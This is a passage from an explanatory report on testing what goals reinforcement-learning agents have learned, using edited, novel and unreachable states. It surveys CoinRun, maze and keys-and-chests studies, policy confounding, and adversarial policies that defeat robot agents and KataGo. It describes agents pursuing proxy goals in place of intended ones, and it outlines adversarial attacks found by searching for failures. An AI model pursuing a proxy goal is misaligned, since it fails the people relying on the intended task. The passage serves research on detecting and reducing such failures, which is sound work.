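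In the corridor, any sequence of moves that opens the door also gives the agent the key, so a tester can't change one without the other through play. Setting the simulator's state directly lets the tester change only one. Unlike an astronomer, the tester can make such an isolated change to the system being studied.

Woodward's condition suggests which edits are legitimate. A simulator that can hold a state also has rules for what happens next, so those rules determine what would follow if the agent went left or right. *Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a poster by Witty, Lee and colleagues about the Amidar work, includes this condition in its definition of an unreachable state, which must still be in the domain of the transition function, the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state.

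The comparison with the tides fails for a trained network. Newton's theory applies the same law to every position of the moon, so observations of real tides support predictions about imaginary ones, but no comparable law exists for the network. A tester can run it in cell 3 without the key and see what it does, but its behaviour in the nine reachable states doesn't imply that result, and the result doesn't imply what it would do in another unreachable state. Woodward's argument justifies asking what the agent would do in such a state. To conclude that a liking for keys explains the result, the tester needs to see the same pattern across several unreachable states, preferably in several agents trained from different random weights.

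Woodward distinguishes incoherent changes from those that are merely physically impossible. He gives a possible example of an incoherent change from general relativity, where one can't specify the distribution of matter and energy without referring to the geometry of spacetime, so it is doubtful that anyone could intervene on the first without changing the second. A similar problem arises in the corridor because its simulator stores only whether the agent holds the key. If the agent doesn't, the key is on the floor in cell 2. An agent that turns back from the open door might be responding to its empty hand or to the sight of the key, and no edit to the stored state can change one without changing the other. To find out which, the tester would have to build a simulator in which the key can be missing altogether.

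## What can a reachable state that training missed reveal about a goal?

The reward determines whether a move is a mistake in reachable states, though it doesn't determine whether leaving the corridor without the key is one. Suppose a tester puts the agent in cell 3 with the key and an open door, a state it never saw on the direct route. If the agent goes left, it delays the exit and collects less discounted reward, so the tester can call the move an error and look for what the agent was relying on.

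### How a routine creates a shortcut

Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, describe how an agent's own routine can teach it the wrong cue, which they call *policy confounding*. In one of their gridworlds, the Frozen T-Maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal on its starting square and must walk to the goal of that colour at the far end. The right goal earns 1, the wrong one costs 1, and every step costs 0.1. The signal appears only at the start, but the network also receives past observations, so the agent can remember it. The shortcut develops in stages:

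1. Early in training, the agent moves more or less at random and can be anywhere in the maze after either signal. It needs the signal to choose a goal.
2. It then settles on one route per colour, going up first after green and down first after purple. The routes don't overlap.
3. From then on, the agent's location reveals which signal it saw.
4. Training now consists almost entirely of these two routes, so the network loses nothing by ignoring the signal after the first move.

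An agent's location can predict its reward when the agent gets there on its own but not when a tester puts it there. If the agent reaches the green goal by one of its usual routes, the signal was green and it earns 1. If a tester puts it at the green goal regardless of the signal, it may earn 1 or lose 1. In Suau and colleagues' definition of policy confounding, a summary of the state, such as location alone, is confounded if it predicts rewards or next states correctly under the agent's policy but not when someone sets it by intervention.

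The test for the shortcut puts ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slide from one route to the other. The ice changes the rules, but the agent could have followed the same paths in the original maze. Agents trained with PPO, a common method that learns only from recent play, could no longer choose the correct goal after sliding.

The researchers also swapped the signal in the network's input and changed nothing else. After 10,000 training steps, the swap strongly affected the agent's choice of move at the top right of the maze. By 100,000 steps, it mattered only at the start. The swapped input is a possible observation, because an agent could see purple and still go up.

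These states may not be strictly novel, since the agent probably passed through many of them while exploring. In the icy maze, the PPO agents' scores rose, then fell once the agents had settled on their routes, so the agents lost an ability they had learned. A training log of a visit to a state is therefore weak evidence that the agent can still act well there. Deep Q-learning agents, which replay stored experience, kept performing well when the store held 100,000 steps but got worse when it held only the latest 10,000.

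The ice test shows that the agent tracks its route instead of the signal, but this has two possible explanations. The agent may be heading for whichever goal lies at the end of its route. Or it may be seeking the goal that matches the signal, having learned that the lower route means purple.

### A small change in training can remove the shortcut

Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, finds that the shortcut can depend on how training scores each move. In his example, Key2Door, the agent starts at location 2 of a corridor numbered 0 to 6, with the key behind it and the door ahead. It can see its location and whether it has the key. Once it has learned to fetch the key first, it always has the key from location 3 onwards. The test starts it at location 6 without the key, a state it could have reached in training by walking straight to the door.

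Suppose the network has begun to ignore the key. Some training methods strengthen each move in proportion to its expected return, written Q. At location 6, going right is worth 1 with the key and 0 without it. Every success then strengthens "go right at location 6", while a failure does nothing to weaken it. Other methods use the *advantage*, which subtracts the average return V that the network expects given what it attends to, here only the location:

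A = Q − V

| Chance of choosing the best move | Chance of having the key at location 6 | Advantage of going right with the key | Advantage of going right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

As the agent improves, success at the door becomes routine and barely changes the network, while the rare failure has a large effect. Common cases have less effect because, as Suau proves, the advantage of a move in a given state always contains the factor 1 − P, where P is the probability of that state and move given what the network attends to.

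In all three of Suau's gridworlds, agents trained on raw returns did well in training and badly in the test, while agents trained on advantages did well in both. Many versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch before using them. This rescaling removed the benefit, and Suau suggests that this is why the earlier PPO agents failed.

His results also suggest another explanation, that using the advantage may help partly by keeping behaviour varied. In the T-Maze, agents trained on advantages kept using a variety of routes, so their location never fully revealed the signal. Suau draws no conclusion about more complex environments and does not guarantee that the method works even in simple ones.

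A rescaling step in the training code can make agents with the same maze, reward and starting square track different things. If a tester finds a shortcut in one agent, another agent trained on the same reward may not have it.

### Taking over from another agent

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, tested agents in states that other agents had reached. They trained 160 agents, ten for each combination of four simulated robots and four learning methods. They recorded 200 runs by each agent, kept the best 100 and took five states from each run. Another agent then took over in each state and had to keep the robot from falling.

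On the Humanoid, a two-legged robot that is hard to balance, PPO agents failed from 81.6 per cent of the states left by other PPO agents, which were trained the same way and differed only in their random seeds. The paper's abstract compares this with a failure rate of 3.9 per cent in "regular testing", which, according to the results table, is how often the original agents failed when they carried on from their own states. That low rate shows that a competent agent could nearly always have kept the robot upright from there. Agents trained with SAC, a method that encourages varied behaviour, failed from 38.0 per cent of other SAC agents' states, against 0.9 per cent for the original agents. On the four-legged Ant, which is much easier to balance, PPO agents failed from only 3.5 per cent of other PPO agents' states.

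Lan and colleagues saw that each of the SAC agents kept the robot's upper body in a different posture. An agent that takes over from another has to change the posture without losing balance. Suau and colleagues see this as a simple form of policy confounding, since an agent that always runs in one posture can learn moves that work only in that posture.

A fall reveals almost nothing about the agent's goal, because an agent that wants to run forward and one that only wants to stay upright would both avoid falling if they could. Lan and colleagues cut the failures without changing the reward, so the reward wasn't the cause. They started some training runs from states in the agent's own past, favouring those where its value estimate was low. When the agents started from other SAC agents' states, the failure rate dropped from 38.0 to 5.8 per cent, and performance from the normal start did not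 suffer. These agents switched the robot to their own posture and kept running. A goal test that begins with a handover would be much more informative with agents like these.

On the Humanoid, the SAC agents' value estimates predicted falls to some extent. The estimates averaged about 590 in the agents' own states. In other SAC agents' states, they averaged 305 where the new agent went on to succeed and 103 where it failed. This is more encouraging than the result in Amidar, where the network's estimates stayed too high while the agent stood still. But on Hopper, a one-legged robot, the corresponding averages were 363, 355 and 337, too close together to be much use.

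### More exploration helps in both kinds of level

If narrow practice causes these failures, broader practice should reduce them. Weltevrede and colleagues (2023) tested this in Four Rooms with reachable and unreachable levels. The reachable levels were the 40 training levels with only the agent's starting square and direction changed. The unreachable levels also had a doorway arrangement that training had not included.

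All agents trained for 500,000 steps and began with many random moves. The share of random moves fell to its minimum over 50,000 to 500,000 steps, depending on the agent. Agents that explored for longer scored about the same on the training levels, but they chose the best move in more of the reachable states and did better on both sets of test levels. A perfect training score is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave a few squares off its usual route.

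More exploration isn't always better. Weltevrede and colleagues (2026) compared their explore-first method with methods that explore heavily throughout training. Agents that explored heavily throughout tried a larger share of the possible moves but did worse on new levels, probably because their value estimates were less accurate.

The coloured cross also shows how a reachable test can replace an unreachable one. Testing on a white background, which no training level had, revealed that some agents chose their moves by colour. A tester could find this out using only colours from training. On the background where the agent starts at the top of the cross, the best first move is down. One step right takes the agent to the end of the right-hand arm, where the best move is left. If it tries to go down there, it is probably following the colour. The reward would have penalised that choice in training,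 and only the pairing of colour and position is new.

### Legal positions can still break an agent

A reachable state can still be a poor place to test an agent's goal. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents to beat fixed agents in simulated robot games. In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47 per cent of games. The adversarial blocker won 86 per cent without ever standing up, lying on the ground in contorted positions instead.

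To find out why, they gave the runner a false view in which the opponent stayed in a typical starting position. The runner then did worse against a normal blocker, losing 78 per cent of games, but won 99 per cent against the adversary. The adversary had therefore been winning almost entirely because the runner could see it, rather than by getting in the way. The same network ran to the finish line once it could no longer see the adversary, so its earlier losses were not evidence that it had some other goal.

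Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the losses, because opponents that moved at random or lay limp also put the runner in unusual situations but won less than 1 per cent of games. Victims were less robust in a penalty shootout, where these opponents won between 30 and 50 per cent. The adversary was more damaging because its training searched for situations in which the victim failed. Testers should be as wary of game positions found by searching for failures as of the edits inside a network that Liu and Chen found by searching for a particular result.

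Very strong agents have the same weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their adversary could make only legal moves, so every position it produced was reachable from the empty board. Although it loses to amateurs, it won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, usually by luring KataGo into letting it capture a large ring of stones.

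Wang and colleagues contrast their own attack, which does not falsify the move history, with one that adds two moves to the board. KataGo also receives the recent move history, and after such an edit that history implies that KataGo chose a seemingly poor move.

KataGo's developer later added positions from these attacks to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new version of the attack still won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 program. Another version won 56 per cent against the May 2024 program, even when KataGo searched very deeply. The extra training made the attack less successful but did not remove the weakness.

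KataGo beats professionals in ordinary games, so a blunder in a rare kind of position explains these games much more simply than a goal of losing its stones. A tester can guard against mistaking a blunder for a goal by choosing test states before seeing how the agent behaves in them, and by checking that another agent can play well from those states, as Lan and colleagues did.

In games with an opponent, whether a state is reachable also depends on which opponents the tester permits. If the opponent may make any legal move, the positions an adversary creates are reachable and probably novel. If the tester counts the opponent's usual way of playing as part of the environment, a new opponent changes the rules. Gleave and colleagues use the second description when training the adversary, treating the fixed victim as part of its environment. A tester should specify the permitted opponents as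 well as the permitted starting states.

### Goals that coincide in every reachable state

A reachable test can separate location from the key in Key2Door, where only the agent's routine links them, but no reachable test can separate the key from the open door in the five-cell corridor, where the rules link them.

If two goals require the same moves in every reachable state, agents that pursue them perfectly will pass the same tests in those states. Passing can rule out shortcuts that fail in at least one reachable state, but not a proxy that requires the same moves as the intended goal in all of them.

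For example, suppose each arrangement of doorways in Four Rooms appears in training with only one goal square. One agent might head for the square marked as the goal. Another might ignore the marker and go to a position it memorised for each arrangement, such as "with these doorways, go to the bottom left corner". Both could act perfectly from every square and facing every direction, so the reachable test levels can't distinguish them.

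The unreachable levels in the 2023 experiment provide some evidence, because the second agent has no memorised position for a new arrangement of doorways. But each of those levels keeps the goal square where it was in the training level it came from. If the new doorways resemble the old ones, the second agent may recall the old position and still reach the goal. To distinguish the two agents clearly, a tester would have to keep the doorways and move the goal square, and no sequence of steps and turns can move it.

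## Is a level with a moved goal object unreachable or only novel?

Whether a level with a moved goal object is unreachable or only novel depends on which starting states the tester permits. In the best-known goal tests, the object is a coin or a piece of cheese that the agent can touch but can't carry, so the agent can't reach the level from the training levels. The level is only novel if the tester also permits starts from a generator that varies the object's position. This choice affects what the tester can conclude about the role of the reward.

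### A coin halfway along the level

In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and ends the game. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin against the wall at the right end. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random accessible place, and the agents generally ran past it.

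The agent cannot move the coin, so a level with the coin halfway along is unreachable from the training levels. The agent gets even further from its training if it runs past the coin. Touching the coin ends the game, so the agent had never stood at the end wall with the coin far behind it, and training had never reinforced any action there.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced how often the agents missed the coin and went to the end, and larger shares helped more. If these agents also trained on 100,000 levels, about 2,000 levels had a randomly placed coin. A new test level has its own platforms and enemies, so it is still unreachable from those 2,000, but it is a typical output of the generator that produced them. Strict reachability from the training levels therefore doesn't explain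 the improvement. The important difference is that the reward had now penalised some agents for running past a coin.

### Coins collected by accident

An agent that only runs right will hit some coins on the way, so a tester needs to know how many. Langosco and colleagues estimated this by making the coin invisible and counting how often an agent touched it anyway. Agents that had only trained with the coin at the end touched visible coins more often than this, so the coin seems to have had some effect on their behaviour, even though they mostly ignored it.

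Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used a different baseline in *CoinRun*. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels. An agent that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right got it in 55.50 per cent. With this many levels, the difference of 3.63 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but the trained agent didn't need to be looking for coins to achieve it. It had learned to avoid monsters and lava, so it would survive longer and run into more coins. The invisible coin is a better control here because it keeps the agent's skill the same.

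Neither baseline shows how often a good coin-seeker would get the coin. Armstrong and colleagues provide a rough comparison with an agent trained by their own proprietary method. The method used unlabelled images from 50 test levels to form two guesses about the reward, a person chose one, and the agent trained on it. This agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. The ordinary agent's success rate was much closer to the random runner's than to this agent's.

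Armstrong and colleagues also show the ordinary agent jumping against the end wall with the coin visible behind it. This behavior is better evidence against coin-seeking than the average score is, because the agent has survived the level and the coin is on the screen. It doesn't show whether the agent is tracking the wall or just moving to the right.

### What the permeable wall adds

While the end wall is solid, the goals of reaching it and moving right are hard to tell apart, because an agent that keeps pressing right stays at the wall. Langosco and colleagues changed the rules by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and kept moving right through it in all of them.

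The agent's first step through the wall is weak evidence that it had learned "move right" rather than "go to the wall". An agent that tracked the wall could also have taken that step, because pressing right against a solid wall had never moved it away from the wall. The later steps are stronger evidence, since an agent tracking the wall should have turned back once it was on the other side. But such an agent would never have seen the wall from that side and may not have recognised it. Overall, the result favours "move right", but a fixed habit of pressing right would explain it equally well.

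The agent's value estimates are more consistent with the wall being its goal than its moves are. Langosco and colleagues compared the estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin didn't discernibly change them at any stage. In a typical run with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but it kept going.

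These images include the end of a level with a coin, which is familiar, and the end without one, which is unreachable from the training levels. Since the coin and the wall always appeared together in training, the network could predict the reward accurately from the wall alone. A tester who relied on the value estimate would conclude that the agent's goal was the wall and wrongly predict where it went next.

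### Cheese outside the corner

In the first maze experiment, whether a test level is unreachable or only novel depends on the choice of generator. Procgen's maze generator puts the cheese in a random place. Langosco and colleagues changed the generator for training so that the cheese was always in the top right corner, then tested the agent with randomly placed cheese. Their test levels are unreachable from the training levels but are the standard levels of the original game.

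They also let the cheese appear in a larger region around the corner during training. As the region grew, agents became better at reaching cheese anywhere in the maze, but they still used location as a guide until the region was quite large.

Mini and colleagues studied the network trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5-by-5 region. They ran it on 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside that region and the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at what they call the decision square. The mouse had to leave the route to the corner to get the cheese, so it was much less likely to reach the cheese by accident than a CoinRun agent was to hit a coin. The mouse got the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes.

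Someone who always predicted that the mouse would get the cheese would therefore be right 71.4 per cent of the time. Mini and colleagues raised this to 82.4 per cent with a statistical model that used three distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right square
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

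The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these distances was larger. Leaving out the first reduced the model's accuracy to 75.9 per cent, while leaving out either of the others reduced it by less than one percentage point. The cheese's distance from its old location therefore improved the model's predictions more than the distance the mouse had to walk.

The third distance is surprising because an agent that values cheese and discounts later rewards should care only about the number of steps. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby makes the mouse more likely to pursue it. They are more confident that step count has an effect than that straight-line distance does, because the distances are correlated. In a follow-up post, Peli dropped a fourth predictor, used in an earlier analysis, because its effect was a statistical artefact.

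Mini and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that the network has several goals and that the maze determines which one the mouse pursues. The network might instead have one goal and recognise cheese less reliably in unfamiliar places. Their experiments inside the network make this less likely but don't rule it out. They found 11 channels, each a grid of activity, that tracked the position of the cheese. In 200 mazes, they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, this changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent when it was in the same place. When the replacement activity corresponded to cheese far from the corner, the mouse often ignored it, just as it often ignored real cheese there.

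They also removed the cheese altogether. The mouse can remove cheese only by reaching it, which ends the game, so a maze without cheese is unreachable even under Procgen's original generator. It becomes a permitted state only if the tester allows games to start without cheese. Mini and colleagues used these mazes to measure where the mouse would go anyway. For a path of t moves, they multiplied the probabilities of the moves and took the t-th root:

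P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

Taking the root stops long paths from scoring low merely because they are long. If the mouse makes each correct move with probability 0.9, a path of any length scores 0.9, although the mouse's chance of making ten correct moves in a row is about 35 per cent.

Without cheese, scores were higher for squares near the path to the top right corner. Placing cheese on a square raised the score for the path to that square. The scores without cheese are evidence of a pull towards the corner region, and the increase when cheese was added is evidence of a second pull, towards the cheese. "Top right corner" only approximately describes where the first pull leads, because in some mazes the mouse went to neither the cheese nor the corner.

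### A yellow gem or a red line

In Langosco and colleagues' second maze experiment, the agent trained with a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so it could not use location as a proxy. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 runs, excluding runs in which it had to cross the red line to get there. They concluded that the agent had generalised by colour rather than shape.

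The test maze is unreachable from the training levels, since the mouse can't add objects or change their colour. An image of it is still a possible observation, because the modified simulator can hold and draw both objects.

The simulator in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) draws the maze at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent. The paper reports that line objects disappeared from the shrunken image about 50 per cent of the time and gems about 20 per cent. If the two disappear independently, the agent would see only the gem in about 40 per cent of test mazes, and going to the gem in those mazes would not be a choice of colour over shape.

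Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed this problem by using 5-by-5 mazes, new objects that stayed visible, and pure colours. They also removed dead ends so that the mouse could always reach either object without crossing the other, though it might still step on one by chance. In a check with one object invisible, an agent stepped on it about 20 per cent of the time on its way to the visible one, so they treated a choice rate of 80 per cent as a full preference.

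Researchers trained 100 agents to find a yellow line, varying only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the training levels. Most strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. When the line was green instead of red, many preferred the line. A general preference for colour over shape can't explain this, because the gem still had the training colour and the line didn't.

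This happens because the image stores colour as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is high in both red and green. An agent can learn to find a yellow line through either grid. If it relies on the green grid, a red line barely shows up, and a yellow gem is the best match. A green line has the right shape and looks much like the line from training in that grid.

On plain black backgrounds, about as many agents preferred a red line as preferred a green one, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between those two lines explained 56 per cent of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. The colour grid is therefore a large part of the explanation but not all of it.

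Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to find a white line, which appears in all three grids. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A tester who happened to examine that agent would get a clear, repeatable result that holds for almost none of the others.

### More keys than chests

The keys-and-chests experiment changes the number of objects. The agent collects keys in a maze, uses one key to open each chest, and is rewarded only for opening chests. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, but twice as many keys as chests in the test.

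No state in the test game can be reached from the training levels. Opening a chest uses up one key, so the number of unopened chests minus the number of keys, including those the agent is carrying, never changes during a game. This difference is always 3 in a game that starts with 3 keys and 6 chests, and always −3 in one that starts with 6 keys and 3 chests. The agent therefore can't get from the test game back to a familiar state, however it plays.

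The agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless and the delay reduced its discounted reward. It may have learned to pursue keys for their own sake, but every key had been useful in training, so it had no chance to learn that a key could be worthless. The agent in the corridor had the same problem, because it had only seen an open door while holding a key.

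Some of the agent's mistakes are harder to explain as a false belief about chests. The top right corner of the screen shows the keys the agent already holds, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to collect those pictures. This suggests it was tracking anything that looked like a key. It is also a natural version of the painted-cheese test, because the agent pursued a picture of an object that wasn't there to collect.

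The table classifies the edits in these experiments.

| Edit | If only the training levels are permitted | If the tester permits more |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the coin | Unreachable | Novel, if coins may start anywhere |
| Making the end wall permeable | Changed rules | Still changed rules |
| Moving the cheese | Unreachable | Novel under Procgen's original generator |
| Removing the cheese | Unreachable | Novel only if games may start without cheese |
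| Showing a gem and a line together | Unreachable | Novel, if levels may contain both |
| Reversing the numbers of keys and chests | Unreachable | Novel, if the numbers may vary |

### Levels that distinguish two goals

Reachability doesn't determine whether a level is useful for a goal test. A maze with new walls and the cheese still in the corner is unreachable from the training levels, but a cheese-seeker and a corner-seeker will go to the same place. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define usefulness separately, calling a level C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal scores more than C below the best possible score for the intended goal.

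For example, suppose the cheese is four moves to the left of the mouse and the corner is three moves to the right. The proxy gives a reward of 1 for reaching the corner for the first time, and γ is 0.9. Walking straight to the cheese is worth 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 under the intended goal. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there earns nothing under that goal, so it falls short by 0.73. A mouse that goes to the corner and then returns for the cheese earns the same proxy reward, but it gets the cheese on its tenth move, for a value of about 0.39, and falls short by only 0.34.

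Abdel Sadek and colleagues call such levels "possibly" distinguishing because some policies that are best for the proxy do worse than others by the intended goal. The definition can also include levels that don't help a tester. Suppose eating the cheese ends the game and the cheese blocks the only route to the corner. No policy can earn the proxy reward, so all policies tie for best on the proxy, including one that never moves. The level counts as distinguishing because that policy misses the cheese, but a mouse that set off for the corner would eat the cheese on the way. Before using a level, a tester should check that the behaviours they want to compare differ there.

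A *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift* occurs when the fraction of distinguishing levels is larger in deployment (β) than in training (α). In the original CoinRun and maze tests, α was zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied α in three grid games of their own, including versions of the corner maze and of keys and chests. With ordinary training, agents in those two games still pursued the proxy until about 10 per cent of the training levels were distinguishing. In the third game, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, 1 per cent was enough to stop agents pursuing the proxy.

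Langosco and colleagues' success with 2 per cent in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold. At 1 per cent, the training generator ordinarily produces corner mazes with moved cheese, and the reward has favoured going to the cheese in many of them. The agent can still run to the corner, and a tester can't blame this on training having left out that kind of level. Permitting a wider set of starts shows that the reward could have corrected the behaviour, but not that it did so often enough.

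Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training methods that favour levels where the agent's score is far below the best possible one. In the corner maze, all of these methods produced cheese-seeking agents when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing. When a level editor could create new distinguishing levels, training could succeed even if the original generator produced none. The editor adds new starting layouts during training, so the reward can shape the agent's behaviour on layouts that would otherwise appear only in a test.

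One of their tests kept the walls and the mouse's starting square fixed and put the cheese in 122 different places. Better training methods, or more distinguishing levels, increased the share of those places where the mouse got the cheese. Like the results of Mini and colleagues, this suggests that asking whether an agent seeks the cheese or the corner is often too simple, because an agent can track the cheese in one part of a maze and not in another.

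### Consistent choices between unfamiliar objects

The most systematic evidence comes from Brown and Young, who tested many pairs of objects instead of one pair of goals. Their agents earned 1 for reaching the rewarded object and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. The 12 training objects combined three colours with four shapes. Twelve agents each trained on one object, and 96 copies of them then trained on a second object, making 108 agents in total.

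The tests added green and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. This gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 games with each pair, and Brown and Young recorded whether it reached the first object, the second, or neither within 200 steps. These agents had trained with only one object at a time, so all 276 kinds of test level were unreachable from their training levels. The test levels would be only novel if the training generator could draw any two objects.

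Nothing in training required an agent's choices between two unfamiliar objects to fit together. To test whether they did, Brown and Young gave every object a score V for each agent, using the formula behind chess ratings:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

If an agent chooses A over B in 80 per cent of games, and B over C in 80 per cent, the odds are 4 to 1 in each case. The formula then predicts odds of 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent, for A over C. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

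They calculated the scores from three-quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. The predictions were 89.73 per cent accurate across 297 agents, including some that also trained with an unrewarded second object. A few of those had already seen green objects, although none had seen the two new shapes. The accuracy figure excludes near-ties, where the rates differed by less than 10 percentage points.

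This is good evidence that the agents had not lost their competence, because random wandering could not produce choices that predicted other choices so well. But it doesn't show that they pursued every object. On average, objects scored below the option of reaching neither. The prediction for a pair also leaves out runs that reached neither object. If an agent reached A three times, B once and neither 96 times, it would count as preferring A by 75 to 25. A tester should therefore report how often the agent reached anything, as well as how consistent its choices were.

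Consistent preferences also don't show which feature an agent tracks. An agent that always went to whichever object was brighter in the red grid would have perfectly ordered preferences. Its scores could predict new choices well, but it would be wrong to interpret them as a liking for yellow or for gems. To find the feature, a tester has to vary colour and shape separately and check what the agent receives in each grid. When Brown and Young averaged the scores by feature, shape influenced choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect. Black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. Langosco and colleagues' result for the yellow gem is therefore not a general rule about how such networks choose.

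Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, so a consistent set of preferences could still be an accident of one training run. But they also built a model that predicts preferences from the sequence of training objects alone. It picked the preferred object in 79 to 88 per cent of clear cases, depending on how they treated games in which the agent reached neither object. If the preferences were mostly accidents of the seed, such a model could not predict them this well.

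The large differences between seeds in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiment may be partly due to their choice of yellow. A yellow line appears in two colour grids, so the reward does not determine which grid the agent uses. Brown and Young's red and blue objects each appear in only one.

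## How can a wrong goal be told apart from a loss of competence?

Suppose a tester moves the cheese to the left of the maze and the mouse goes right. The mouse may be heading for the corner where the cheese used to be, or the unfamiliar picture may have disrupted the network so that it picked "right" without pursuing any goal.

Researchers use the term "goal misgeneralisation" only for the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues require that the agent still act capably while it appears to optimise some other reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) similarly requires the agent to be robustly capable with respect to the wrong goal in the new situations. It also proves that training in an environment where several goals fit the reward may produce such an agent.

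To claim that an agent has learned a wrong goal, a tester has to show that it is competent in the edited levels as well as in ordinary ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked both. Their agents did well on levels where the proxy and the intended goal coincide. On levels where the two goals differ, the trends in proxy reward mirrored the trends in true reward, which suggests that the agents could still pursue the proxy there. The second check works only for a proxy that someone has thought of, because an agent with a third goal would earn little of either reward and look incompetent.

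### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues turn the distinction into a calculation, using the two kinds of description that Orseau and colleagues compare: an agent that pursues a goal, and a device that looks up its move for each input in a table. Let τ be the path that the system took. The probability of that path under each kind of description is

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

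The first sum runs over possible reward functions R and the second over possible devices d, and η is the weight that each one has before anyone sees the path. A policy counts as misgeneralising its goal if it earns little reward in the test and p_agt is larger than p_dev on average. If both kinds of description start out equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is

P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

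The same quantities show which goal fits best, since the probability of each goal R given the path τ is proportional to p(τ | R) · η(R).

Langosco and colleagues tried this in a 20 by 20 grid, using scripted paths that imitated four things a trained policy might do. They gave equal weight to every accessible square as a possible goal. An agent takes a best move towards its goal with probability 1 − ε and errs otherwise. The calculation averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1, so it allows for clumsy agents. A device responds to the type of square in front of it.

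| Case | What the scripted path does | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Shortest route to the usual goal square | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Wrong goal | Goal moves, path still leads to the old square | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Lost competence | Random moves from a new start, for up to 50 steps or until the path crosses the old route and follows it | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
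| Robust | Shortest route to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Smaller logarithms mean a better fit. The calculation identifies the lost policy only narrowly, because random moves follow neither a goal nor a table. It does not distinguish the policy with the wrong goal from the robust policy, so the tester has to tell them apart by looking at the reward or at which goal fits best.

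These cases are easy because the lost policy moves at random and the others never make a mistake. A real network can fail in less random ways. The main Amidar agent, for instance, mostly stood still, and a device table could describe that behavior very well.

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limited practical use. A sensible prior over goals is hard to define, and the sums quickly become intractable in large environments. One could estimate p(τ | R) by training an agent on each candidate reward and recording its paths, but nobody could do this for every possible reward.

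The priors can decide the result even in a small grid. Suppose a mouse walks ten squares to the right along an empty row and stops at the end. About 1 goal in 400 predicts this walk. A device that looks at the square ahead and its own last move, as in the original version by Orseau and colleagues, needs only two correct entries in its table, one for the first move and one for "moved right, empty square ahead". With four possible moves, a randomly filled table has both with probability 1/16. Both descriptions then fit the moves equally well, so the priors favour the device by about 25 to 1, ignoring a small contribution from neighbouring goals. This seems reasonable, because a walk along an empty row doesn't show that the mouse would go round a wall to reach the end.

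More general priors bring other problems. If the devices include every possible computer program, some of those programs can do an agent's planning, and describing an agent as a device adds only a fixed length to the description. Penalising slow programs makes agents and devices distinguishable again, but Orseau and colleagues note that everything may then look like an agent, because the agent description isn't penalised for the time its planning takes. To correct this, they reduce the prior weight of each goal, so whether a system is classed as an agent depends partly on the size of that reduction.

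A mouse drawn to both the cheese and the corner poses a further difficulty because it may switch goals partway. Orseau and colleagues allow for this, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t. Langosco and colleagues left this out, so a competent mouse that switched goals halfway would fit their agent description badly.

### How breakdowns weaken the evidence

A simpler calculation, with illustrative rather than experimental numbers, shows how much a tester loses by not knowing whether the agent is still competent. The mouse is at a junction with the corner to the right and the cheese to the left. A competent corner-seeker goes right with probability 0.95, and a competent cheese-seeker does so with probability 0.05. A mouse that has lost its competence goes right with probability 0.5, whatever its goal was.

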